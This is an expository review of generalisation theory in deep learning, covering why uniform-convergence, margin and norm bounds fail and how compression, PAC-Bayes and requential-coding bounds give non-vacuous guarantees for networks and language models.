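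Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the reply does not address deep learning, where double descent attracted the most attention. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measurement to neural networks, including networks with one hidden layer that distinguish cats from dogs. In another experiment, building more suitable assumptions into a network cut the training needed to find a good solution from about 100,000 steps to 100 and lowered the effective number of parameters. A network can therefore learn a much simpler function than its size suggests, and how simple depends on its inductive bias.

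### What the VC theorems still establish

These results don't contradict the VC theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues put it, low capacity is sufficient and necessary for a guarantee that covers all data sources, but a model can predict well on a particular source without such a guarantee.

A class can have infinite VC dimension and still have no estimation error. One example is the class of all rules that agree with one fixed rule except at finitely many inputs. This class shatters every finite set, because the exceptions can produce any labels. If the inputs vary continuously, every rule in the class has the same test error, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. But if there are only a thousand possible inputs, the exceptions can cover all of them, and a learner that has seen a hundred examples may choose a rule that is wrong on every input missing from its sample.

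## Why bounds that cover every model in a class can fail

The random-label experiments did not rule out bounds that use properties of the trained network, such as its margins or the size of its weights. From 2017 on, researchers published many bounds that use quantities like these instead of the number of weights.

### Margins, weight norms and distance from the start

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score. The margin on an example is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If most training examples have large margins, small changes to the weights leave the network's answers on those examples unchanged, so a bound can treat many nearby weight settings as one rule.

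Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined two such bounds, one by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues and one by Peter Bartlett and colleagues. In Neyshabur's version, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a term of order

(ρ·L·√h)/(γ·√n) · s₁s₂…s_L · √(t₁²/s₁² + … + t_L²/s_L²)

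with logarithms left out. Here n is the number of training examples, L the number of layers, h their width and ρ the length of the longest input. The spectral norm s_k is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer k can stretch a vector. The distance t_k is the square root of the sum of squared changes that training made to that layer's weights.

The product of the spectral norms limits how much a change in the input can change the scores, because ReLU units never enlarge a difference. The last factor measures how far training moved the weights relative to their size. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any answer, but it also doubles the product of the spectral norms, so such rescaling does little to improve the bound.

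The product of the layers' spectral norms can grow exponentially with depth. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product is 32 for five layers and 1,024 for ten. Bartlett's version of the bound has the same product but measures the distance differently, which removes the explicit factor L√h.

### Bounds that grow with the data

These bounds are usually vacuous, but they might still fall at the same rate as test error when the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by training networks on subsets of MNIST. They trained each network until 99% of its training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable. The table converts their fitted rates into the effect of ten times as much data.

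| Network and training | Test error multiplied by | Bounds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, one example per update | 0.37 | 4.8 |
| Depth 5, width 1,024, 32 examples per update | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.45 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the norm bounds rise as the network improves. A bound based on the number of weights would fall to 0.32 times its value, because its denominator contains √n and its numerator doesn't depend on the data. The numerators of the norm bounds grow with n, because the product of the spectral norms rose in proportion to n and the distance from the starting weights rose at least as fast as n^0.4.

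Measuring distance from a better reference point than the starting weights would probably not help. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from the same starting weights on two independent training sets, and the distance between the two trained networks also grew with the training set size n. Every network on the straight line between them had the same test error, so much of the movement that loosens the bounds seems not to affect accuracy.

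The bounds are also a poor way to compare training methods. With 16,384 examples, increasing the batch size lowered the bounds about a hundredfold, although test error rose slightly. Choosing a larger γ did not stop the bounds growing with n. When γ is the median training margin, the first part of the bound is 50%, and the second part still grew as n^0.48.

One possible cause is that the network's scores spike near its training examples without changing its answers elsewhere. Training margins would then be much larger than test margins, and a margin bound would have to account for the difference. Nagarajan's later thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), reports no strong evidence for this and attributes the failure to uniform convergence itself.

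### A linear rule that fails on a copy of its training set

Nagarajan and Kolter demonstrate the problem with a linear classifier. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A few of the inputs carry the signal 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other D inputs are independent Gaussian noise with variance 32/D, and D is much larger than n.

The weights start at zero, and gradient descent adds each training input multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2n·u, which point in the right direction. The noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

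The score this rule gives an input, multiplied by the correct label, is positive when the rule is right. The signal always contributes 2n·u times 2u, which is 4. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the noise weights and contributes zero on average, with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). On a training example, the noise weights include that example's own noise vector, which contributes its squared length, about 32. The table gives the scores for 1,000 examples and a million noise inputs.

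| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The rule labels every training example correctly and gets only about 4 in 100,000 new examples wrong. But if we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set and keep the labels, the rule gets every example wrong.

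### Why uniform convergence must then be vacuous

A uniform-convergence bound with confidence 1 − δ need not hold for a set of samples with total probability δ. For the remaining samples, it must limit the difference between test error and sample error for every rule in the class. To make the bound as tight as possible, Nagarajan and Kolter shrink the class to the rules that training produces from those remaining samples.

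Let S be a training set and S′ its noise-reversed copy. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely a sample as S. With δ = 5%, the bound can fail for each of them with probability at most 5%, so it holds for both on about 90% of training sets or more. Because the bound covers every model in the class, it must then limit the gap between the test error of the rule trained on S and that rule's error on S′. The test error is close to zero and the error on S′ is 100%, so the bound can't be lower than about 100 percentage points.

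Excluding the bad copies would not fix the bound. S′ is bad only for the rule trained on S, and is an ordinary sample for almost any other rule. Excluding one sample from every pair would exclude half of all samples.

Two-sided bounds that give each rule its own limit fail for the same reason. A norm bound also fails, because the length of the weight vector is about 6√n. This cancels the √n in the denominator, so the bound stays the same however much data there is.

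Uniform-convergence bounds can fail even without high-dimensional inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter also describe an artificial learner that returns the true rule, except that it gives the wrong answer on −x for every training input x. With Gaussian inputs, its test error is zero, but it mislabels the whole set of negated training inputs, so the best uniform-convergence bound is 100%.

### Two hyperspheres

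To test whether ordinary training produces such rules, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to tell which of two spheres an input point was on. The spheres were centred on the origin in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1.

As the training set grew from 4,096 to 65,536 points, test error fell roughly as 1/√n. The researchers then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label. Because the points are spread evenly over both spheres, the new set is also a typical sample from the same distribution. The network misclassified every point in the new set, even when the set had more than 60,000 points.

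Pictures of the decision boundary show why. Near a training point, the boundary bulges outwards or inwards far enough to put both spheres on the same side. Near a random new point, it usually runs between them. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many small distortions around the training data that new examples almost never hit.

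The evidence for this conjecture is limited. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the test data and the moved points perfectly, so the argument no longer applied. The network also misclassifies fewer of the moved points when the training set is too large for the network's size. The results don't cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which the best large language models trained on scarce data relied on.

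### Applying uniform convergence to a simpler model

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a rule with few parameters and a good VC bound. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that this would not explain why the original rule predicts well. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that such a simpler model, which they call a surrogate, can carry part of the explanation. They split the generalisation gap of the trained model into three parts:

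gap = (test error of the model − test error of the surrogate) + (gap of the surrogate) + (training error of the surrogate − training error of the model)

Only the surrogate's gap needs uniform convergence. The other two parts are average differences between the model and its surrogate, so rare samples such as S′ have little effect on them.

They apply this to minimum-norm regression, where the model fits noisy training data exactly. The surrogate is the minimum-norm solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. In the earlier case of five useful features, 10,000 nearly irrelevant ones, 100 examples and a noise variance of 0.1, the model's test error is about 0.115 and its training error is zero. Of this gap between test and training error, the surrogate's training error on the noisy labels accounts for 0.1, fitting the noise adds about 0.005, and the surrogate's own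 gap adds about 0.01.

Uniform convergence fails when applied directly to the trained model. Negrea and colleagues prove that if a class contains the trained model with probability above two thirds for every sample size, the two-sided bound for that class cannot converge to 1.5 times the noise variance or less. The model's true generalisation gap can approach the noise variance, so a direct bound cannot show that the model is close to the best possible.

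The surrogate is a tool for proofs. Nobody can compute it for a real dataset, because that would require knowing which part of each label is noise. For a deep network, it is also unclear which simpler model to choose.

### Covering only the rules that fit the data

Another way to avoid the counterexample is to require the bound to hold only for rules with zero error on the sample. The rule trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong, so the bound would not have to hold for that rule on S′.

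Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a bound of this kind for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and at least as many features as examples. Let B be a limit on the length of the weight vector, at least as large as the length of the true one, and let T be the total variance of the features. Every rule within this limit that fits the training data exactly has an expected squared error of at most

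(1 + a small term)·B²·T/n

where the small term vanishes as n grows. In the example with 10,005 features, the minimum-norm solution has a squared length of about 1.87 and T is 15. With 100 examples, B²T/n is about 0.28. The true error is about 0.115, and a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.1, so the main term is informative. The theorem itself guarantees less, because its small term need not be small with only 100 examples.

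Earlier results already implied a similar bound, but with a large leading constant and extra logarithms. More data cannot make up for a large constant when a model fits noisy labels exactly. Koehler and colleagues use a bound whose leading constant approaches 1 to recover, in a slightly more general form, the conditions under which interpolation does little harm. The bound covers every exact fit whose weights have a small enough norm, so it also shows that the small norm matters here, rather than some other feature of the minimum-norm solution.

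They extend the method to solutions that minimise the sum of absolute weights. They see no reason why bounds like theirs should hold only for Gaussian data, but their proof relies on Gaussian data and does not cover deep networks.

### Bounds in one direction

The rules in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples have a low test error but a high error on some other sample. A guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, in which the test error is much higher than the training error. Their theorem therefore does not apply to a bound that limits only how far the test error can exceed the training error.

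Such bounds are hard to obtain. PAC-Bayes bounds, which the next section explains, usually limit only how far test error exceeds training error, but they apply to networks with randomised weights. Nagarajan and Kolter studied two standard ways of converting them into bounds for a single network and found that both also limit how far training error exceeds test error. For one of the conversions, the bound in the linear example is at least about 22 percentage points, however small the test error is. A bound of 22% would show that the network does better than a coin toss, but it could not explain a test error of 4 in 100,000.

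### Which measures track test error

A bound that is far too large can still be useful if it ranks networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* tested the rankings given by about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, varying settings such as width, depth, batch size and learning rate. It compared each measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by generalisation gap.

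Many measures based on weight norms predicted generalisation poorly, and some tended to be higher for the networks that generalised better. Measures of sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, predicted generalisation best overall.

An average over many settings can hide consistent failures in some of them. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore judged each measure by its worst result across different kinds of change to the network or its training. By that standard, no measure did better than a coin toss at predicting whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink. A measure can, for example, predict the effect of the learning rate fairly well but the effect of width poorly.

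### Why no formula can be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a model is overparameterised, no bound that depends only on the training set and the trained rule can be close to the true error for every learning method and every source of data. The result applies to margin and norm bounds.

A simple case shows why. Suppose there are far more possible inputs than training examples, and consider two situations:

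- A random rule h determines all the true labels, and the learning method always returns h. Its test error is zero.
- The true labels are random, and the method returns a random rule that agrees with them on the training set. Its test error is close to 50%.

The training set and the returned rule have the same joint distribution in both situations. A bound calculated only from these two must usually be about 50% to be valid in the second situation, so it will usually be about 50% in the first too, even though the true error there is zero.

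Letting the bound depend on the learning method helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues show that if a method learns certain data sources well, no bound for it can be tight on all sources. The theorems still allow a bound to be tight on the sources that matter in practice, but this requires assuming that real data come from those sources.

Bartlett and Long proved in 2020 that no tight bound on the error above the noise level can depend only on the trained rule and the sample size. Bounds for exact fits avoid this limit because they also use the fact that the training error is zero.

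### Non-vacuous bounds for wide shallow networks

Despite these limits, Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained bounds below 100% for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They measure the distance from the starting weights by a path norm:

κ = |v₁|·(change in unit 1) + … + |v_m|·(change in unit m)

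Here m is the number of hidden units, v_j is the weight from unit j to the output, and the change in a unit is the distance its incoming weights moved during training. For inputs of length 1, the bound on the gap is of order

(κ + ‖v‖·a)/√n

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector of output weights and a is the typical length of the hidden layer's output before training. Logarithms are again left out, and the width enters directly only through them.

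Earlier bounds multiplied the total change in the hidden weights by the total size of the output weights. The path norm instead multiplies the change in each unit's hidden weights by the size of that unit's output weight, so a large change in one unit contributes little if its output weight is small. If a network has m hidden units, all its output weights equal 1/√m, and only one unit's hidden weights change, the path norm is smaller than the earlier product by a factor of √m, which is 512 for 262,144 units.

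The widest network Lei and Xie tested had about 270 million weights and was trained on 13,007 images to tell handwritten ones from sevens. For photographs of aeroplanes and cars, they used up to 131,072 units and 10,000 images. Their bound was the only one in the comparison that stayed below 100% in every setting.

This is an improvement for networks with about 20,000 weights per example, but the standard is lenient. Guessing between two almost equally common classes gives an error of 50%, so a bound that allows a gap of up to 100 points excludes very little. Training also stopped once the training error fell below 10%, or after a fixed number of passes, which probably kept the weights close to their starting values. The experiments varied the width but not the number of examples, so they do not show whether this bound avoids the growth with n that Nagarajan and Kolter found.

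### A separate complexity for every trained network

Li and Xu's bound for deep networks, in which the effective dimension fell as networks grew, gives each trained network its own complexity instead of using one figure for the whole class. Before seeing the data, we choose a probability distribution over all rules. The complexity of a trained rule is −log p, where p is the probability that a rule drawn from this distribution behaves almost the same as the trained one. The bounds for prompts similarly used the probability of one exact prompt. Counting all similar rules together lets us apply this idea to real-valued weights, where any exact setting has probability zero.

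For a fully connected network, Li and Xu show that this complexity is roughly a sum over the layers. Each layer contributes the total number of its inputs and outputs, multiplied by the effective dimension of the features it receives. If the features vary in only a few directions, most of the layer's weights hardly affect its output on the data, and those weights do not add to the bound.

The table compares this complexity with the VC figure for the smallest and largest networks in two series of experiments. The last column shows the square root of the ratio of this complexity to the number of training examples, leaving out constants.

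| Network and data | Weights | Actual gap, points | VC figure | Li and Xu's complexity | Implied bound, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64, MNIST | 6.0 million | 2.1 | 930 million | 64 million | about 3,300 |
| Fully connected, width 4,096, MNIST | 115 million | 2.1 | 21 billion | 48 million | about 2,800 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 7.5 | 67 million | 8.8 million | about 1,300 |
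| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 5.8 | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million | about 720 |

For the widest fully connected network, the new complexity measure is less than 1/400 of the VC figure, and the spectral-norm figure is about 10¹⁶. Among the ResNets, the new measure falls overall as the generalisation gap shrinks, while the VC figure rises fortyfold. But on MNIST the new measure falls by a quarter while the gap stays about the same, and all four implied bounds are vacuous.

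The guarantee that Li and Xu prove without further conditions depends on how the features vary over the whole source, which nobody can observe. Using the variation in the training sample instead requires another condition, and they leave open whether real networks satisfy it. Their theorems cover only fully connected networks, so the figures for the ResNets are just an empirical measure.

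## Bounds based on how far a trained network can be compressed

Li and Xu's measure gives each trained network its own complexity, but that figure is difficult to guarantee from the training data alone. A simpler measure is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network exactly. Compressing the network into a file gives an upper limit on this number, and a short enough file guarantees a small generalisation gap.

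### From file size to test error

Suppose we choose a code before seeing any training data. The code gives every rule a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. If a rule's string is B bits long, tosses of a fair coin would produce it with probability 2^(−B). A sequence of tosses can begin with at most one rule's string, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 over all rules.

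The bound then takes four steps.

1. For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε to e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of training examples.
2. We allow a total failure probability of δ and give each rule the share δ·2^(−B), so rules with short strings get larger shares.
3. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives each rule its own limit.
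4. The shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule therefore stays within its limit, including the one that training returns.

For errors between 0 and 1, the result is

test error − training error ≤ √((B·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 5.9 percentage points. A network with 10 million weights stored at 4 bits each takes 40 million bits, which gives a vacuous limit of about 370 points. Keeping the limit below 10 points requires compressing the network to at most about one bit per 35 training examples.

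The bound for a finite class of M rules is the special case in which every string has log₂ M bits. The bound for natural prompts is another special case, in which the code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a prompt of probability p. An ordinary file does not mark its own end, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* corrects for this by adding about 27 bits to a 10,000-bit file.

Unlike a VC bound, this bound can be smaller for true labels than for random ones. At most 2^B rules can have strings of B bits or fewer. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so a network that fits random labels almost certainly needs about 166,000 bits. The limit on its gap is then at least 107 points, which is consistent with the observed gap of 90. A network with the same architecture trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description.

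### A prior over networks

A code amounts to a probability distribution over rules in which a rule with B bits has probability 2^(−B). PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s, start directly from such a distribution, called the prior P. Training may then return a second distribution, Q, instead of a single network. The bound replaces B·ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from P, and adds a small logarithmic term.

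This can save many bits when the exact weights don't matter. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well with any value in an interval of length 0.02. If Q spreads the weight evenly over that interval, the divergence is ln 100 nats, or 6.6 bits, compared with 32 bits for an exact value. A weight that can take any value between −1 and 1 adds nothing to the divergence. If a network has 10 million weights but only 10,000 need this precision and the rest can take any value in that range, the total is about 66,000 bits, and with a million examples the limit on the gap is about 15 percentage points. The guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from Q.

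*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* describes an early success from 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on MNIST. The bounds were non-vacuous for the true labels and vacuous for noisy ones. The networks had many more weights than training examples, and Dziugaite and Roy searched for a Q that made the bound low. Later PAC-Bayes bounds also covered single networks. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues bounded the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%.

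### When a small network can compute the target

Compression bounds usually require finding a short description of the trained network. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that requires only that some small network, called the teacher, computes the true labels. The student is the larger network that learns from those labels.

Their training method is guess and check. It draws all the student's weights at random, tests the network on the training data, and starts again until a network labels every example correctly. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the same function as the teacher. Such a network should turn up within about 1/p draws, so the method in effect chooses from a list of about 1/p rules drawn without looking at the data. The argument for finite classes then shows that

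(ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough for a test error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. The quantity ln(1/p) has the same role as B·ln 2.

Buzaglo and colleagues bound p by counting how many of the student's weights must have particular values. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's and the remaining units don't affect them. The weights into the remaining units can then have any value. A function that needs few units can therefore be computed by many more settings of the weights than one that needs them all, so uniformly chosen weights are more likely to compute it.

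In a plain network, every copied unit must have a weight of zero on each superfluous unit in the layer before it. The number of constrained weights is therefore roughly the teacher's width times the student's width, summed over the layers. The count is smaller if each unit has a factor that multiplies its weighted sum, as in batch normalisation. Setting this factor and the unit's constant term to zero switches off the unit, so each superfluous unit adds only two to the count.

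The table shows how many examples are enough, according to the theorem, to guarantee a test error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The networks have 4 inputs, one output and 4-bit weights, and the teacher has three hidden layers of 16 units.

| Basis of the guarantee | Student with layers 256–128–64 | Student with layers 512–256–128 |
|---|---|---|
| All the student's weights | 2.36 million | 9.26 million |
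| Teacher–student theorem, plain units | 351,000 | 695,000 |
| Teacher–student theorem, units with scaling factors | 83,000 | 133,000 |
| The teacher's weights alone | 36,000 | 36,000 |

Doubling the student's width nearly quadruples the first figure but raises the third by only 60%. So, provided the units have scaling factors, the number of examples needed depends mainly on the size of the teacher and only weakly on the student's width. This contradicts the simple VC comparison, in which the larger network needs more data whatever the target is.

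The theorem requires that the labels contain no noise, that the teacher has the same number of layers as the student, and that every weight takes one of a fixed set of values that includes zero. A version for labels that the teacher does not fit perfectly needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, but it requires a margin between the training inputs and the teacher's boundaries. On Gaussian inputs, they found margins so small that this version was no better than the one for discrete weights.

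The result also concerns random networks that fit the training data, not networks trained by gradient descent. It shows that few of these random networks predict badly. In the example with scaling factors and the smaller student, with 100,000 training examples, it is almost certain that fewer than one in 10⁶² of the fitting networks have a test error above 5%. Gradient descent would do badly only if it tended to find networks in this tiny set, which the theorem does not rule out. Experiments by Chiang and colleagues in 2023 found that guess and check predicted as well as gradient descent, but they could use only a few dozen training examples because guess and check is so slow.

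Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for the theorem to account for ResNet-18's test error of about 30% on ImageNet. The teacher could have at most about an eighth of ResNet-18's channels and 241,000 weights. It would also have to label every image correctly, which no network of any size does.

### Language models

Language modelling complicates these bounds because the loss has no upper limit, as a model can give the correct token an arbitrarily small probability, and because the tokens in a text are not independent. Treating whole documents as the independent examples leaves too few examples, since modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. The first non-vacuous bounds of this kind required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged its predictions.

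Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, instead bound the expected loss at each position, given the text that precedes it in the training data. To keep the loss finite, they mix the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. They also store each weight with only a few bits, which is called quantisation. For a vocabulary of V tokens, their bound is

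expected loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + quantisation loss

Here C is B·ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Earlier bounds of this type had √C instead of C in the term with ln V, which makes the bound much looser when C is small.

A model trained on the usual 20 tokens per weight and stored at 3 bits per weight has a C of about 1/9. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Finzi and colleagues put the total margin at about 1.8 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Adding this to the training loss of about 2 nats gives a bound of about 3.8, which is nearly twice the training loss but still informative, because uniform guessing has a loss of about 11. The guarantee is for a noticeably altered model, in which uniform guessing supplies about a tenth of the probability in every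 prediction.

The paper evaluated the bound with 4-bit weights on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per weight. The largest model was excluded because its quantisation failed. For the others, the bound improved with size, since both Σ and the loss from quantisation fell. But the largest term, C·ln V, stayed at about 1.5 nats, because the number of bits and the amount of training text both grow in proportion to the number of weights.

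For C to fall, the code's length must grow more slowly than the number of weights. Finzi and colleagues estimated that the information in the Pythia models grows roughly as the square root of their size. They subtracted the final loss from the training loss at each step and added up the differences. By this estimate, a model's information content would fall below its size at 4 bits per weight between 20 and 30 billion weights. The estimate cannot support a guarantee, because it is not the length of an actual code.

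### Describing the training instead of the weights

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a valid code with the desired property. It builds on an older idea, prequential coding, which describes a model by describing its training data. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the model's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it in the same way. They repeat this for each batch, and the receiver ends up with the trained model, however many weights it has.

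But the receiver also has an exact copy of the training data, and most of the bits pay for details that the model never learns. In requential coding, the model trains on text it has generated itself, and a second model decides which of that text to use. The second model is the teacher, which trains on real data in the ordinary way. The student is the model being described. Each step works as follows:

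1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from a shared random seed, so the receiver can generate the same list.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a random procedure that makes the chosen batch statistically the same as one drawn from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits only the number of that candidate.
4. Both copies of the student train on the chosen batch.

If the student makes the same predictions as the teacher, the first candidate works and the message is only a few bits long. Otherwise the message takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is now the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's. The total length depends on how much the teacher and student disagree during training, not directly on the number of weights or the randomness of the data.

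Sending a real model this way is impractical because the sender has to examine about 2^KL candidates for every batch. For a batch of half a million tokens, a disagreement of a hundredth of a bit per token would mean about 2^5,000 candidates. Qiu and colleagues avoid the search by drawing each batch from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training. The bound only requires that a code of the calculated length exists, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the actual length would almost always be close to the calculated one.

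For models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, this code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The prequential code was longer than a file storing every weight at 32 bits. Larger models also had shorter requential codes at the same loss, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold, because a larger student learns more from each batch and so stays closer to the teacher. The same happened with ensembles of up to eight models. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this advantage comes from the extra computing larger models use to encode and decode, and that smaller models might compress further with similar computing.

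### Bounds at a fixed amount of data

These codes give bounds that improve with model size even when the data stay the same. Qiu and colleagues applied the bound of Finzi and colleagues to models trained on 2 billion tokens. On web text split into single characters, the bound on expected loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats. The bound also fell with size on ordinary tokenised text and on small images, as did the measured test loss.

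Quantisation could not have produced this result. For a billion weights at 4 bits each and 2 billion tokens, C·ln V alone is about 15 nats with a vocabulary of 50,000, which is worse than guessing. At 20 tokens per weight, Qiu and colleagues report codes of about 1 bit per weight, which reduces that term to less than 0.4 nats, compared with 1.5 at 4 bits. Bits per weight also fell as a power of model size once they left out the smallest models. If this trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero as models and their training data grow together.

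Repeated data have the opposite effect. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for many passes over 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but its code kept growing while the number of distinct tokens stayed the same. The bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, and they interpret this rise as a prediction of gradual overfitting.

That prediction has the right direction but probably comes much too early. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, repeated passes over the same text lowered test loss considerably. One possible reason is that the code never gets shorter, even though a model may forget some of what it learned early in training. The bound may therefore count information that the final model no longer holds.

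### Which network the guarantee covers

The requential guarantee applies to the student, which has trained on generated text. The theorem does not bound the test loss of the teacher, the model that someone would ordinarily have trained. We can, however, measure the difference between their losses on real text, which was small and about equal to their divergence per token.

Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that other compression bounds have the same limitation. These bounds generally don't control how the original network relates to the modified one, so a tight bound for the modified network may be of little use for understanding the original.

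Sometimes the original network has no short description. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so a short description would also limit how far training error can exceed test error. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the trained rule therefore needs at least about 2,900 bits for most training sets of 1,000 examples, although its test error is nearly zero. Those bits record the noise in the training inputs.

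Than and Phan propose a bound for unaltered networks, based on dividing the data into regions. In its computable version, the margin added to the training error depends on how many training examples fall in each region, not on the network. For one large ImageNet network with a validation error of 20%, they report a limit of 30%, so the margin is at most 30 points. But the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a generalisation gap of about 95 points. If the regions depend only on the images, the same margin would apply to that network, so a margin this small cannot be valid.

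### Whether a preference for simple networks explains good prediction

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that code-length and PAC-Bayes bounds already explain why large networks predict well. In this view, a learning method needs a large hypothesis class and a preference for compressible rules among those that fit the data, and large networks seem to have this preference.

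One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the power of x. On three regression problems, it did at least as well as a polynomial of degree 2 and an unpenalised one of degree 15 at every training set size. With few examples, it matched the degree 2 polynomial because the penalty kept the coefficients of higher powers small unless they were needed to fit the data. With many examples, it could fit patterns too complex for the degree 2 polynomial.

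Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the simplicity of a single model depends on the chosen encoding, since the same rule can be short in one encoding and long in another. They know of no theorem that connects any such notion of simplicity to good prediction. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a class of rules, and a class with few rules keeps its guarantee even if each rule is very complicated.

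In the code-length bound, simplicity depends on the encoding. If we swap the strings that encode the 10,000-bit network and the 40-million-bit network, the new code is just as valid, but the first network's limit rises from 5.9 to about 370 points while its test error stays the same. Two codes in actual use also order models differently by length. At equal loss, a larger language model takes more bits than a smaller one under 4-bit quantisation but fewer under requential coding.

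Code length is still useful despite this, because the bound requires the code to be fixed before anyone sees the data. If we chose the code afterwards, we could give any trained network a one-bit string, and with a million examples the bound would appear to guarantee a gap of at most 0.14 points. We can use any code fixed in advance, or fix 1,024 codes and choose among them after training, which adds only 10 bits. If the trained network then has a short string and a low training error, the bound on its true error is also low, without any assumption that the world is simple.

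This guarantee applies to an individual network, so it is a theorem of the kind that Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt. But it is not a theorem about simplicity, because the proof uses only the fact that few rules can have short strings. It would work equally well with a code that gave the shortest strings to the most convoluted rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the related point that Wilson's theorem is essentially a classical bound for a sequence of growing classes.

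Wilson also holds that these bounds account for networks that fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well. The code-length bound gives little support for this. Suppose there are two classes and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. Recording which labels are wrong takes about 0.72 bits per example, so describing a network that fits every label almost certainly takes at least that many. The upper bound on its test error is then at least 50%, the error rate of random guessing, however much data there is. A sharper version of the bound for rules without training errors lowers this to 39%, still almost twice the 20% that the best such network could achieve. PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem if every network in Q fits the noise.

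Even where the bound is tight, it assumes the short code and low training error without explaining why real data allow both, or why gradient descent finds such networks. Wilson suggests that real data and neural networks share a tendency towards low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a substantive assumption about the data that may hold in some fields but not others. They cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of ReLU networks towards simplicity is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for tabular data.
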